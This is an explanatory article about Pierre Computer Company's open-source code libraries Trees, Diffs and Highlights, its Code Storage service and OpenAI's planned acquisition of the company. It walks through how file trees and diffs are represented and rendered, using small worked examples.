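# Pierre's open-source Trees, Diffs and Highlights tools and their acquisition by OpenAI

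## Pierre, its code libraries and the OpenAI deal

Pierre Computer Company (Pierre) is a San Francisco software company that makes tools for storing, displaying and reviewing computer code. Three of those tools are open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code that anyone may read, change and build into their own programs. Trees lists the files in a project, Diffs displays what changed between two versions of a file, and Highlights colours code to make it easier to read. Most people come across these libraries inside other companies' products, such as OpenAI's coding tool Codex, because none of the three is a finished application.

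On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre. By 6 December 2026, neither company had announced that the deal had closed, so Pierre still owns the libraries.

### From a code-review site to libraries

Jacob Thornton and Ian Ownbey, who met as early engineers at Twitter, founded Pierre in 2023. The company joined the Winter 2023 batch of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, which lists a team of ten with Thornton as chief executive and Ownbey as chief technology officer. Thornton also co-created Bootstrap, a kit for building web pages that became one of the most popular open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 2016 he and Ownbey started a mobile app called Bumpers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase eventually bought it, and they spent the next five years leading a product team there. OpenAI would be the second large company to buy one of their businesses.

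Their first product under the Pierre name was a code review website, which they opened to a small group of testers. In their launch post, they complained that GitHub had barely changed code review since its early days. They said that reviews lacked context and took too long, that people who were not engineers could not easily take part, and that discussion got lost when it moved to chat programs. On Pierre's site, developers could explain their changes beside the code, reorder the changes and break a large proposal into smaller pieces. A site like that has to list a project's files and show what changed in each one, which Trees and Diffs now do in other people's programs.

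### The basic concepts in one small project

Suppose a programmer is writing a work timer that runs in a web browser. The project has three files: a description, the timer itself and a short piece of code that formats the time. The programmer keeps them in Git, the standard system for recording the history of a project's files. Each time the programmer saves a state of the project to that history, Git stores it as a commit, which anyone with a copy of the history can go back to.

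The programmer now decides that the pause between work sessions should last ten minutes instead of five. Git compares the old timer file with the new one and produces a diff, a record of the lines that differ:

```diff
 const work = 25;
-const pause = 5;
+const pause = 10;
 const rounds = 4;
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The other two lines did not change, and Git includes them to show where the edit belongs.

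On a team, the programmer would usually submit this edit as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others review before it is merged into the project. With only one line changed, a colleague can read the diff, perhaps ask why the programmer chose ten minutes, and approve it in seconds.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal set by a person. If the programmer asks an agent to let users choose their own pauses, the agent may edit all three files, add a settings page, write tests and return a pull request of several hundred lines, which somebody still has to read. If several agents work at once, several such proposals arrive together, and the speed and clarity of the display matter much more than they did for a one-line change.

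The developer of a review tool could write that display from scratch or install a library that already does the job. JavaScript developers, who write most of the code that runs in browsers, usually get libraries as npm packages, which are named and versioned bundles of code from a public registry called npm. The package for Diffs is named `@pierre/diffs`. Pierre Computer Company's documentation for it, also titled *@pierre/diffs*, describes two ways to use the library. A developer can pass in two versions of a file or a diff that Git has already produced, and the library draws the result on the page. Pierre provides separate components for plain JavaScript and for React, a widely used framework for building web interfaces.

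A browser does more work to draw code than ordinary text, partly because of syntax highlighting, which colours keywords, strings, comments and other parts of the code. In the timer, `const` might appear in purple and `10` in blue. Each coloured fragment typically becomes a separate element in the DOM, the browser's in-memory tree of page elements. The four lines above need perhaps two dozen elements. At ten fragments a line, a 20,000-line change would need 200,000 elements, enough to make a page slow. Virtualization avoids this problem by keeping in the DOM only the part of the document that is in or near the visible area.

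### Releases up to November 2026

The libraries are young. Diffs was the first to reach a stable version, and most of its published history falls within 2026:

- In early January, the blogger Stefan Judis noted that Diffs had just reached version 1. Judis admired the documentation but had not yet tried the package.
- By March, Diffs was at version 1.1.3. In the notes for that release Pierre Computer Company listed performance work, a reworked parser for files with merge conflicts, and a way to accept or reject changes one at a time.
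- In April, Pierre Computer Company's *Trees* page offered that library as a preview, version 0.0.1-beta.4. It could already mark added, modified and deleted files.
- By June, Pierre Computer Company had brought Diffs to version 1.2.7. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 4,907 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, for the repository that holds Pierre's open-source code.
- By 4 November, Highlights was out. OpenAI described it that day as a recent release.

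By convention, a version 1 release means that developers can build on a package without expecting its interface to change with every update, while a beta carries no such assurance. Diffs had therefore been a stable product for about ten months when OpenAI announced the purchase, and Highlights was new. Pierre Computer Company had earlier also used the package name `@pierre/precision-diffs` for Diffs on a preview version of its documentation site.

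### What OpenAI announced

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and the app in which people direct it and review its work. In a statement on 4 November, OpenAI wrote that anyone who has browsed files or reviewed a change in that app has "already used Pierre's Trees and Diffs libraries". OpenAI named only those two libraries in this claim about Codex.

When OpenAI (2026) turned to Pierre's other work, it praised Highlights as a very fast highlighter that updates the display as a developer types or an agent streams code, but did not say that Codex uses it. It also praised the edit mode in Diffs, which lets a reviewer correct a line on the spot, without saying that the Codex app includes it. OpenAI praised Trees and Diffs for handling large amounts of code "with uncompromising performance" (reproduced in Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company*, 2026), but gave no measurements.

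*OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms of the deal, so the price is unknown. Closing depends on customary conditions, including regulatory approval, and until then OpenAI and Pierre remain separate and independent companies. OpenAI did not say which regulators must approve the deal or when it expects them to decide. A day later, *OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) still described the deal as subject to those approvals. For now, Pierre's own team therefore decides what goes into the libraries, and everything OpenAI said about them, including its pledge to keep Pierre's open-source projects open source, concerns the period after the deal closes.

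Codex already contained Trees and Diffs, so OpenAI did not need to buy Pierre to use them. OpenAI's stated reason for the purchase is that the systems around Git need to evolve as more of its own engineering work happens in parallel, and it wants Pierre's team to help adapt them to the way people work with coding agents. Two days before the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described Pando, its in-house, Git-compatible source-control backend. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Pando cut the median delay in sending changes to the server by nearly 80%.

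Some observers read the deal as a move against GitHub, according to Deutscher. Hsiao made the broader argument that competition is spreading from coding assistants to the systems that store, review and manage what the assistants produce. The founders' old complaints about GitHub lend the first reading some support, but OpenAI's statement focused on Codex and did not mention GitHub. Hsiao's reading fits the evidence better because the purchase also includes a commercial service for storing code.

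### Code Storage, the hosted service

That service, Code Storage, is a different kind of product from the libraries, and the announcement treats it differently. Developers who install Diffs run a copy of the code inside their own programs, while Code Storage users pay to keep files on servers that Pierre operates. If Pierre stopped operating, installed copies of Diffs would still work, but a product that kept its users' projects in Code Storage would have to move them.

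*Code Storage*, Pierre Computer Company's guide to the service, describes it as managed Git infrastructure for other companies' applications. For example, a website might let people describe an app in ordinary language and have an agent write it. The website can use a few lines of code to create a Git repository, which stores a project and its earlier versions, for each visitor's project. It can then save commits and merge changes through the same interface, without visitors needing to know that Git is involved.

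Some features are useful mainly for agents. With the timer project, a company could start several agents from the same commit, have each build its own version of the settings page, compare the diffs and promote the best one. The unsuccessful attempts can stay on ephemeral branches, which are temporary and separate from the project's normal history. Another of Pierre's guides explains how to show an agent's branch as a live diff that refreshes as new work arrives. Pierre was still adding more ordinary functions in spring 2026. Pierre Computer Company's *Changelog* (2026) lists merging on 24 April and blame, the Git command that shows which commit last changed each line, on 12 May.

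A member of the Pierre team who posts on the forum Hacker News as fat20h compared the service to GitHub's infrastructure layer, redesigned for software to call directly and tuned for language models. The team had spent more than 18 months on it, with help from early GitHub staff. In a launch note, Pierre Computer Company described the system as quorum-based, meaning that a write counts once enough of the servers that hold copies have accepted it. The company also claimed that reads and writes run about 60 times faster than in similar systems built on S3 or R2, the general-purpose file stores of Amazon and Cloudflare. The best-known customer result also comes from Pierre. Deutscher took it from a case study on the company's site, which said that Lovable, a start-up whose AI builds apps, cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%.

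Lovable is one of several AI companies that depend on the service. According to Pierre Computer Company's *Code Storage* (2026) page, Bolt, Amp, Poke and Parahelp also use it, and customers store memory files, design work and legal documents there as well as code. Some of these customers make their own coding tools, so the purchase would leave them storing their users' work with a competitor.

OpenAI plans to build Code Storage's features into Codex. It wrote that customers can keep using the service after the deal closes while that work continues, but it did not say whether Code Storage will remain a separate service afterward.

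## Trees: navigating a project's files

Trees draws the panel of files and folders that coding tools usually show beside the code. Programs often receive a project's files as a flat list of paths, each naming the folders that contain a file and then the file itself. Trees turns that list into rows that users can open, close, search and click.

### From a list of paths to rows

Suppose an application gives Trees these three paths:

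```text
README.md
src/index.ts
src/components/Button.tsx
```

The list has no separate entries for folders, but Trees can work them out from the slashes. `README.md` has no slash, so it belongs at the top level. `index.ts` is inside `src`, and `Button.tsx` is inside `components`, which is itself inside `src`. The tree therefore needs five rows, three for files and two for folders. With every folder open and the files in their original order, the panel looks like this:

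```text
README.md
src
  index.ts
  components
    Button.tsx
```

The developer chooses whether the tree starts fully open, fully closed, open to a certain depth or with particular folders open. If `src` starts closed, the reader sees only two rows.

Trees identifies each item by its full path. When somebody clicks the last row, Trees gives the application `src/components/Button.tsx`, not "row 5" or "Button.tsx". A row number would change if somebody closed a folder higher up, and a large project may have dozens of files called `index.ts`. A path changes only when somebody renames or moves the file or one of its folders, and an application that stores comments or open tabs by path then has to update them.

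DiffsHub, Pierre's web app for reading changes from GitHub, connects Trees to Diffs through file paths. Neither library depends on the other, according to BaseHub's *How are diffs and trees libraries integrated in diffshub?*, which the AI model GPT-5.5 wrote from Pierre's source code. When a reader clicks a file in the tree, DiffsHub looks up its path in a table that matches each path to a diff, opens the diff if it was collapsed and scrolls to it. Another developer could use Trees with a different diff viewer or without one.

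### Folding a chain of folders into one row

Some projects, particularly those written in Java, keep their files under several folders that contain nothing except another folder. A plain tree needs six rows for the path `src/main/java/com/example/App.java`, and a reader may have to open five folders to reach one file. If the developer turns on an option named `flattenEmptyDirectories`, Trees combines the folders:

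```text
src/main/java/com/example
  App.java
```

The option's name is a little misleading, because none of these folders is empty. Each folder in the chain has only one child, which is another folder. In the first project, `src` keeps its own row because it contains both `index.ts` and `components`. Adding a `src/test` folder to the Java project would give `src` two children, and the combined row would have to start at `main`.

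### Preparing the paths before they reach the browser

Before Trees can draw the first row, it has to group the paths into folders and sort them. This takes no noticeable time for three paths, but with 100,000, the browser would repeat a substantial job on every page load. Browsers usually run a page's JavaScript on the same thread that responds to clicks and scrolling, so the page could freeze until the job finished.

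Pierre Computer Company therefore recommends raw paths only for demos, tests and very small trees that do not change. For larger projects, it provides two functions that a developer can run on the server:

- `prepareFileTreeInput` accepts an unsorted list and shapes it into a tree in advance, so the browser can skip that step.
- `preparePresortedFileTreeInput` accepts a list that is already in its final order. The browser then skips the extra sorting as well, which makes this the fastest of the options.

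A server can prepare the paths once and send the same result to every visitor. If an application's file list exists only in the browser, the paths have to be prepared there, which Pierre treats as a fallback. Pierre does not say how many files a tree can have before it stops being small, so developers have to find that point by testing their own projects.

### Changing a tree without rebuilding it

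Preparation helps with the first display, but the files may keep changing while the panel is open. A coding agent can create, rename and delete dozens of files in a few minutes. If Trees rebuilt everything after each change, it would repeat work the server had already done.

SlexAxton (2026), a maintainer of Trees, tackled this problem in *Hack in a new Tree Structure, or "oh god, every file"*, an experimental pull request from the end of March. SlexAxton wanted to change the tree in place, but saw that a new internal structure would not be enough. If an application added one file by passing in the complete list again, Trees would still have to rebuild the tree to find the new path. SlexAxton proposed that the application pass in only the new files instead.

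SlexAxton closed the pull request on 10 April without merging it, but by June Trees had an interface like the one it proposed. Trees now keeps a project's paths in an internal engine called the path store. An application can add, remove or move a single path, or batch many such operations. Trees also distinguishes the visible rows from the full set of paths. If a reader closes `src` in the first example, three rows disappear from the panel, but their paths stay in the store.

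When DiffsHub loads a large change, it reads the files one by one and adds them to the display in batches. If the tree already holds 10,000 paths and another 50 arrive, DiffsHub sends Trees 50 additions and a small update to the Git marks. It replaces the whole list only when the new list does not continue the old one, as BaseHub explains.

### Limiting the rows on the page

Trees virtualizes its panel, so the browser handles only the visible rows and a small buffer around them. A panel 320 pixels high fits about 11 rows of 30 pixels each. With eight spare rows above and eight below, the browser would handle fewer than 30 rows at a time, even if the project had 100,000 files. Pierre Computer Company cautions that large expanded trees and broad searches can increase that number.

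The developer has to give the panel a definite height so that Trees can work out how many rows fit. A larger buffer makes scrolling smoother but gives the browser more to draw. Neither setting shortens the time Trees spends grouping and sorting paths, so Pierre advises developers to prepare the paths before adjusting the display.

### Searching, selecting and moving files

Trees searches paths and not the contents of files, which the application never gives it. The developer can choose among three ways of showing the results. If somebody searches the first project for `button`, they work as follows:

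- `hide-non-matches` leaves `Button.tsx` and the two folders above it, and hides everything else. Pierre recommends this mode for most applications.
- `collapse-non-matches` keeps the same three rows visible and closes any unrelated folders.
- `expand-matches` opens the folders that lead to `Button.tsx` and leaves the other rows in view.

The first mode suits someone who knows the file's name, and the other two help someone who also wants to see what surrounds the file.

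Trees keeps selection separate from focus. A user can select several rows, while the focused row is the one where the next keyboard command will take effect. For example, a user could leave two files selected and move the focus to a third to rename it. The keyboard moves focus only among visible rows, so searching or closing a folder changes where the focus can go next.

Developers can let people drag files and folders to new places, and can lock certain files or refuse certain destinations. In Pierre's example, nobody can drag `package.json`, which describes a JavaScript project, or drop anything into `dist`, a folder that usually holds generated files. After a drop, Trees reports which paths moved and where, but it does not move the files on disk. The application has to do that, and if it fails to, the panel will no longer match the project.

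In March, Pierre Computer Company listed keyboard dragging among the features of an early preview. Its June guide has no instructions for keyboard dragging, but Pierre asks developers there to make sure that people can reach the main actions without a mouse. This leaves developers partly responsible for the accessibility of their applications.

### Marking what Git has changed

Trees can mark a file as added, modified, deleted, renamed, ignored or untracked. An untracked file is one that Git has not yet started to record. Trees does not run Git itself, so the application has to supply a status for each path that needs a mark. Suppose an agent has edited `index.ts` and created `Button.tsx`. The tree would then carry these marks, written out here in words:

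```text
README.md
src               contains changes
  index.ts        modified
  components      contains changes
    Button.tsx    added
```

The application supplied only the two file statuses, and Trees added the marks on the folders. It can identify which folders to mark from the path of each changed file. For example, `src/components/Button.tsx` is inside both `src/components` and `src`. The marks are most useful when folders are closed, because a reviewer can follow them to the changed files without searching through hundreds of other folders.

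Trees does not watch the project for changes, so the application has to send new statuses when a user switches branches or an agent edits a file. Otherwise, the panel keeps showing the old ones. Developers can add short labels for information that does not come from Git, such as "GEN" beside a generated file. Pierre asks them not to use a Git status for this, because users would mistake it for a real change.

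### Plain JavaScript, React and server rendering

Pierre maintains one version of Trees for plain JavaScript and another for React. Both use the same model, an object that holds the paths, the selection, the search and the rest of the tree's state. In plain JavaScript, the developer creates the model and attaches it to an element on the page. In React, the `useFileTree` function creates the model, and a component displays it.

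In the React version, `useFileTree` reads its options only once, when the component first appears, whereas most React components update when a program passes them new data. If the program later passes it a longer list of paths, the new files will not show up. The developer has to call a method on the model, such as `add` for one new path or `resetPaths` for a new list. This is less convenient, but it means Trees does not have to compare complete lists, which SlexAxton wanted to avoid.

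Either version can start on a server, which writes the first rows into the page's HTML so that a visitor can see the tree before the JavaScript has finished loading. The browser then connects the model to the existing rows, a step called hydration. The server and browser must use the same paths and settings. If the server opens `src` and the browser's model starts with it closed, the two will not match.

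Pierre does not maintain a version of Trees for Vue, another popular framework. In May, an outside developer, onmax (2026), offered one in *feat(trees): add Vue adapter*, a pull request written with help from Codex. SlexAxton knew little about Vue and doubted that Pierre could judge later changes to the code. They agreed that onmax would maintain the adapter as a separate package, and SlexAxton offered to link to it from the official documentation. Vue users would then depend on onmax to keep the package up to date with Pierre's releases.

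SlexAxton also warned onmax that a framework may report a fault when Trees is rendered on the server. Trees puts its rows in a shadow DOM, a part of the page whose styles do not mix with the rest. The browser moves the rows there when it reads the server's HTML, so the resulting page differs from what the server sent. Developers usually have to ignore the framework's warning about this difference. Codex, which reviewed the pull request automatically, found a related mistake. The Vue code also created the server's template in the browser, where it does not produce a shadow DOM, so Trees could try to hydrate rows that were not there.

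### Versions and performance

Pierre first published Trees on npm on 16 March 2026, according to DepScope's automated report *@pierre/trees* (2026). By 22 April it had released six versions, the last of which, 1.0.0-beta.3, is the most recent in the sources used here. In June, Pierre Computer Company still described Trees as a beta whose interface might change slightly between releases.

The interface had already changed noticeably by June. Pierre's March documentation listed a separate entry point for web components, which are custom page elements that work without a framework. The June documentation covers only the plain JavaScript, React and server entry points.

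Pierre's documentation for Trees contains no performance figures, such as loading times, memory use or the size of the largest project tested, and SlexAxton's pull request has no timings either. A developer therefore cannot tell from the documentation whether a project of 100,000 files would open in 50 milliseconds or in two seconds, or how Trees compares with other file-tree libraries. There are still good reasons to expect that prepared paths load faster than raw ones, and that adding 50 paths takes less work than rebuilding a tree of 10,000.

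## Diffs: representing and displaying a change

Reviewers use Trees to find a changed file and Diffs to see what changed inside it. To display a change, Diffs needs a record of which lines differ and where they belong. This section illustrates that record with a three-line file, `file.ts`, in which somebody changes the 2 on the second line to a 3.

### Reading the patch

Git can write out the change as a patch, a text file that records a diff:

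```diff
--- a/file.ts
+++ b/file.ts
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 const x = 8;
-const y = 2;
+const y = 3;
 const z = 9;
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The line with the `@@` signs is the header of a hunk, a continuous changed region with its nearby unchanged lines. `-1,3` means the hunk starts at line 1 of the old file and covers three lines, and `+1,3` means the same for the new file. The body of the hunk has four lines because it contains both versions of line 2. A hunk that starts at line 60 and grows from six lines to 22 would have the header `@@ -60,6 +60,22 @@`.

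Programmers call this format a unified diff, and several tools produce it. Git and Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, can produce byte-for-byte identical output, according to vcs-toolkit-rs' *vcs-diff*, the documentation for a small parser. *All Things Diffs*, a guide from the makers of the code review tool Review Board, warns that no standard defines the format and many variations exist. A patch also does not record its text encoding, the scheme that turns stored bytes into letters. Diffs receives patches as text, so the application has to choose the encoding beforehand. If it chooses the wrong one, accented letters may come out garbled.

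By default, Diffs logs any error it finds in a patch and continues as best it can. A developer can make it stop instead, which is safer if a reviewer might approve a change without noticing that part of it is missing.

### The record behind the display

From the patch above, Diffs builds a JavaScript object. Without the line endings and some bookkeeping, it looks like this:

```js
{
  name: 'file.ts',
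  type: 'change',
  isPartial: true,
  deletionLines: ['const x = 8;', 'const y = 2;', 'const z = 9;'],
  additionLines: ['const x = 8;', 'const y = 3;', 'const z = 9;'],
  hunks: [{
    deletionStart: 1, deletionCount: 3,
    additionStart: 1, additionCount: 3,
    hunkContent: [
      { type: 'context', lines: 1,
        deletionLineIndex: 0, additionLineIndex: 0 },
      { type: 'change', deletions: 1, additions: 1,
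        deletionLineIndex: 1, additionLineIndex: 1 },
      { type: 'context', lines: 1,
        deletionLineIndex: 2, additionLineIndex: 2 }
    ]
  }]
}
```

`deletionLines` holds every available line of the old version, not just the deleted ones, and `additionLines` does the same for the new version. The hunk lists blocks of unchanged and changed lines. For each block, it gives a number of lines and a position in the arrays, counting from zero, but not the code itself. To draw the middle block, Diffs takes one line from position 1 of each array, `const y = 2;` from the old version and `const y = 3;` from the new.

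According to an older copy of Pierre Computer Company's documentation, hunks used to contain the text themselves, and a diff made from complete files also included full copies of both versions, so the lines around a change were stored in two places. Each version's text is now stored only once.

The object also stores how many rows the diff needs. Our change takes three rows with the versions side by side and four in a single column. CodeView, the component that shows many files in one scrolling view, uses these counts to estimate the height of files it has not drawn yet.

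### Finding the lines that differ

Git had already worked out the differences in the patch, but if an application passes in two complete versions of a file, Diffs has to find the differences itself. By default it uses jsdiff, an established open-source JavaScript library based on a method that the computer scientist Eugene Myers published in 1986. The method looks for the fewest line deletions and additions that turn the old file into the new one.

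It starts at the top of both files and moves forward without using an edit as long as the lines match. In our example, it passes `const x = 8;` and stops where `const y = 2;` and `const y = 3;` differ. It tries one edit, either deleting the old line or adding the new one, but neither lets it continue. With two edits, it can do both. The last lines then match, and it reaches the end of both files.

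If the old file has N lines, the new one has M, and the longest series of lines that appears in both in the same order has L, the smallest number of edits is N + M − 2L. Here that is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2, the same answer as before. The method's running time grows with both the length of the files and the number of edits, so it finds one changed line in a 10,000-line file quickly but takes much longer if somebody has rewritten the whole file.

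The smallest set of edits sometimes differs from the edits the programmer made. When somebody adds a function above a similar one, the two may end with identical closing braces, and the diff can attach the wrong brace to the new function. Applying the diff still produces the new file, but the diff is harder to read.

Diffs also compares changed lines for similarity, which can alter how it groups and orders them. This matters when a programmer replaces two lines with three, because a reader wants to see each old line next to its closest replacement. Developers can keep the original grouping by turning the matching off, a setting Pierre Computer Company calls an escape hatch. The company does not explain how Diffs determines similarity.

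Two further settings, both off by default, make Diffs ignore certain differences. One removes the extra character that Windows traditionally puts at the end of each line, which can otherwise make every line of a file look changed. The other ignores spaces at the start and end of lines. This is useful when somebody has only re-indented the code, but in Python, where indentation decides which lines belong to an `if` statement, a reviewer could miss an edit that changes when a line runs.

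A developer can replace jsdiff with `@pierre/patches`, Pierre's own diff library. It uses WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run quickly. If it fails, Diffs normally logs the error and falls back to jsdiff. Pierre's documentation does not name the library's algorithm or give any timings for it. Diffs does not recalculate the hunks in a patch produced by Git, but it still uses the chosen library to mark the changed words within lines.

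### Complete files and patches

Complete files give Diffs the most information. They do not have to come from Git, and Pierre Computer Company suggests comparing snapshots of AI-generated work that have no orderly history. For a new file, the application passes `null` as the old version, and for a deleted file it passes `null` as the new one. An empty file exists but contains no text, so an application that passes one instead of `null` as the old version may show a new file as an edited one.

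Patches are often more convenient, because Git and code-hosting sites already produce them. A patch can cover several commits and many files, and Diffs separates it into one record per file. A patch is also usually much smaller than the files, since Git normally includes only three unchanged lines on either side of each change.

If line 100 of a 200-line file changes, Git's patch contains lines 97 to 103 and the header `@@ -97,7 +97,7 @@`. Diffs can calculate from the header that 96 lines come before the hunk, but it does not have their text. It cannot calculate how many lines follow, because a patch does not give the length of the file. Diffs has a separate message for a gap of unknown size, "More unchanged context may be available".

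To open such a gap, the application has to supply a function called `loadDiffFiles`. When a reader asks for the hidden lines, the following happens:

1. Diffs passes the incomplete record to the function.
2. The function fetches both versions of the file, typically from the application's server, and returns them.
3. Diffs replaces the short line arrays with complete ones. In the example, each array grows from seven lines to 200, and line 97 moves from position 0 to position 96.
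4. Diffs updates the hunks to match the new positions and changes `isPartial` from true to false.

Pierre Computer Company calls this hydration, although it differs from hydration in Trees. Diffs upgrades the existing object instead of creating a new one, so every part of the application that already refers to the object gets the full file. However, an application can easily lose the loaded lines if it parses the same patch again each time React redraws the page, because parsing creates a new, incomplete object. Pierre therefore tells developers to parse a patch once and keep the result.

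The function must also return the exact versions that the patch compares. If it fetches the newest copy of a branch after somebody has pushed another commit, the hidden lines may no longer belong to the change under review. Without the function, expanding the missing context fails with an error.

New and deleted files do not need this step, because their patches already contain every line. Our three-line example does not need it either, but Diffs still marks it as partial because the patch does not show that the file ends after `const z = 9;`.

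Missing context can also affect how a program analyses the lines that are present. If a hunk begins halfway through a long comment, for example, a program that doesn't have the line that opened the comment could mistake the text for code and colour it that way. PyReprism's *Diff processing*, a guide to another tool that parses diffs, contrasts a mode that works from the patch alone with an "accurate full-file mode".

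### Choosing how a change looks

Diffs places the versions side by side by default, with the old one on the left, so it is easy to compare a line with its replacement. The single-column layout puts removed lines above added ones, as in the patch. It leaves more width for long lines and suits a new file, which would leave the left side of the side-by-side layout empty. In either layout, a developer can mark changes with coloured bars, plus and minus signs, or a coloured background.

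Within a changed line, Diffs can mark the exact part that differs. In `const y = 3;` that is a single digit. The options differ more when several words change, as in this edit to a product description:

```diff
-const item = "big red wooden box";
+const item = "small blue wooden bag";
```

| Setting | What Diffs marks in the old line |
|---|---|
| `char` | Scattered letters, wherever the spellings differ |
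| `word` | `big`, `red` and `box`, each separately |
| `word-alt` (default) | `big red` together, and `box` |
| `word-line` | `big red wooden box` in one piece |
| `none` | Nothing within the line |

Character marks show a corrected typo precisely, but they are distracting here because the unrelated words "red" and "blue" share an "e". The default avoids most of this clutter by marking whole words and joining marks that are one character apart. `word-line` looks the least cluttered, but it also marks "wooden", which did not change.

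The definition of a word can vary. Version 8.0.3 of jsdiff changed its word comparison to treat the multiplication and division signs as punctuation instead of letters, according to its *Release Notes*. A tool that relies on that comparison may mark a line slightly differently after an update.

Diffs hides most unchanged code. When it compares complete files, it shows four unchanged lines on each side of a change, one more than Git usually does. In the 200-line file, the reader would see lines 96 to 104, with a bar above them that reads "95 unmodified lines". Each click reveals up to 100 lines, so one click would show all 95. If the bar would hide only one line, Diffs shows that line instead, since the bar would take up as much room. Developers can choose a plainer bar or the patch's own `@@` header, but those styles have no buttons for revealing hidden lines.

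Diffs treats lines over 1,000 characters differently, mainly because generated files often put thousands of characters on one line. It skips the syntax highlighting and word marks and shows only the beginning of the line, with a button for the rest. A change near the end of the line can therefore stay hidden until the reader presses the button. Developers can raise the limit, but the browser then has more work to do.

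### Attaching comments to lines

Diffs lets an application attach content, called annotations, to particular lines. An annotation might contain a colleague's review comment, a warning from an automated test, or buttons for accepting and rejecting a change.

Each annotation has a line number and a side. The side is necessary because `const y = 2;` in the old file and `const y = 3;` in the new file are both line 2. The line number refers to the file, not the row on the screen, so a comment stays with its line when the reader switches layouts or opens a hidden region. An application can use line 0 for a comment about the whole file.

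Diffs displays the comments, but the application has to store them. If a new commit adds ten lines above a comment, the application also has to work out the comment's new position. In edit mode, Diffs moves the annotations automatically while the reviewer types.

Diffs can also draw accept and reject buttons as annotations, and provides a function that updates the record when somebody clicks one. Accepting our change leaves `const y = 3;` as an ordinary unchanged line, and rejecting it restores `const y = 2;`. The function can resolve a whole hunk or a single block within it, and adjusts the line numbers of later hunks. The result exists only in the record until the application saves it.

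A more experimental feature lets the application react when a reader points at an individual word. The application could then show what a function does, as many code editors do. The feature adds elements and attributes to the page, so Pierre warns that it can slow down large files.

### Raw HTML in a Shadow DOM

The lower layers of Diffs produce strings of raw HTML, which the browser turns into page elements. Many web applications instead build their pages from components, which a framework such as React keeps track of. If every coloured word were a React component, React would have to manage thousands of objects for a long diff. Pierre Computer Company says it uses raw HTML because "browsers are rather efficient at rendering raw HTML".

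The same strings work in React, in plain JavaScript and on a server, so Pierre does not have to write a separate renderer for each. Developers can also use the lower layers directly and put the HTML wherever they like. The standard components draw the code without waiting for syntax highlighting and add the colours later. The choice of highlighter affects how long the colours take to appear.

Diffs then puts the HTML into a Shadow DOM, as Trees does with its rows. This keeps its styles separate from those of the surrounding page. Otherwise, a website's spacing rule for ordinary text could misalign the line numbers and the code, and styles from Diffs could change the rest of the site. Developers can still set fonts, colours and spacing through variables that Diffs reads from the page.

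If those variables are not enough, a developer can inject other styles through the `unsafeCSS` option. Pierre does not guarantee that these styles will keep working after an update, even one that only fixes bugs. A company that wants its diffs to look very different from Pierre's may therefore have to fix its styles after an update.

The barrier also creates extra work. *On Rendering Diffs* (amadeus, 2026), published on Pierre's site, explains that each wrapper contains its own stylesheets, theme and icons. The extra work hardly matters for one file, but it adds up in a large review, so CodeView reuses old wrappers to avoid it.

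Pierre Computer Company also credits Shadow DOM and CSS Grid, the browser's system for arranging elements in rows and columns, with "fewer DOM nodes and faster rendering", but does not compare them with another approach. Grid could plausibly reduce the number of elements, since it can align line numbers and code without a separate container for every row. A Shadow DOM does not remove any elements by itself, and its clearer benefit is keeping styles separate.

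### Merge conflicts

A merge conflict occurs when two people change the same part of a file and Git cannot combine their work. Suppose one branch sets `y` to 3 while another sets it to 5. Git writes both versions into the file and leaves the decision to a person:

```text
const x = 8;
<<<<<<< HEAD
const y = 3;
=======
const y = 5;
>>>>>>> new-limit
const z = 9;
```

The lines after `HEAD` come from the current branch, and those after the equals signs come from the incoming branch, here called `new-limit`. The `UnresolvedFile` component turns the markers into a readable display, treating the current lines as deletions and the incoming lines as additions. Git has already separated the two versions, so Diffs does not need to compare them.

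The reader can keep the current version, the incoming version or both, and Diffs shows the resulting file immediately. Keeping both makes sense when two people have each added an item to a list. In this example, it would declare `y` twice, which JavaScript does not allow. Diffs combines the text without checking whether the program still runs.

Pierre labels `UnresolvedFile` experimental and says it may change in future releases. The component also doesn't support edit mode, so a reader who wants `y` to be 4 has to make that change elsewhere. In plain JavaScript, an application can handle each decision itself, for example to save it immediately. The React version manages the decisions internally, so the application has to start the component afresh to reset the file.

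### What a line-based diff leaves out

Diffs colours code according to its syntax but compares it as plain text, so a line such as `const y = 2;` either matches another line or does not. This works for any programming language and for ordinary prose, but it hides some things a reviewer would like to know.

Moved code is the most common example. If a programmer moves a 40-line function from the top of a file to the bottom, a line-based diff shows 40 deletions and 40 additions. The reviewer has to compare the two blocks to find out whether the programmer also edited the function. Splitting a long statement over several lines causes a similar problem, because the lines change even though the program does the same thing as before.

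A syntax-tree diff compares the structure of the code. A program first parses each version into a tree, in which a file contains statements and each statement contains smaller parts. Our second line would become a declaration with the name `y` and the value 2. The comparison could show that only the value changed, from 2 to 3. A tool with move detection could match the 40-line function in its old and new positions and show only the edits inside it. Extra line breaks usually would not appear in the result, because they do not alter the tree.

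In a Hacker News discussion of CodeView in May, which tech-for-dev reproduced, a user called nerdypepper described rendering massive diffs as "cool but ultimately a gimmick" and asked when anyone would actually read 500,000 changed lines. nerdypepper would rather see code-hosting sites offer syntax-tree diffing. The criticism is fair about reading every line, but a reviewer may still need to open a huge change to inspect a small part of it.

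A diff tool that compares syntax trees needs a parser for every language, and half-finished code may not parse. Matching two trees generally takes more computation than matching two lists of lines, and the result can be hard to lay out if code has moved between several places. Reviewers may also need to see things the tree leaves out, such as a comment that no longer describes the code. A syntax-tree view would therefore work better alongside the line-based view than in place of it.

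PyReprism, a less computationally demanding option, keeps the ordinary diff but uses each file's language to separate changes in code from changes in comments and blank lines, and to detect purely cosmetic edits. Pierre's documentation doesn't describe this kind of analysis or a syntax-tree mode. An application could run a separate tool and add its findings to Diffs as annotations, such as a note that a function came from another file.

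Neither method shows whether an edit is right. If `y` is the number of times a program retries a payment, changing it from 2 to 3 might fix a fault or charge a customer twice. Which one happens depends on how the rest of the program uses `y`, and that code may be in the collapsed part of the file or in another file.

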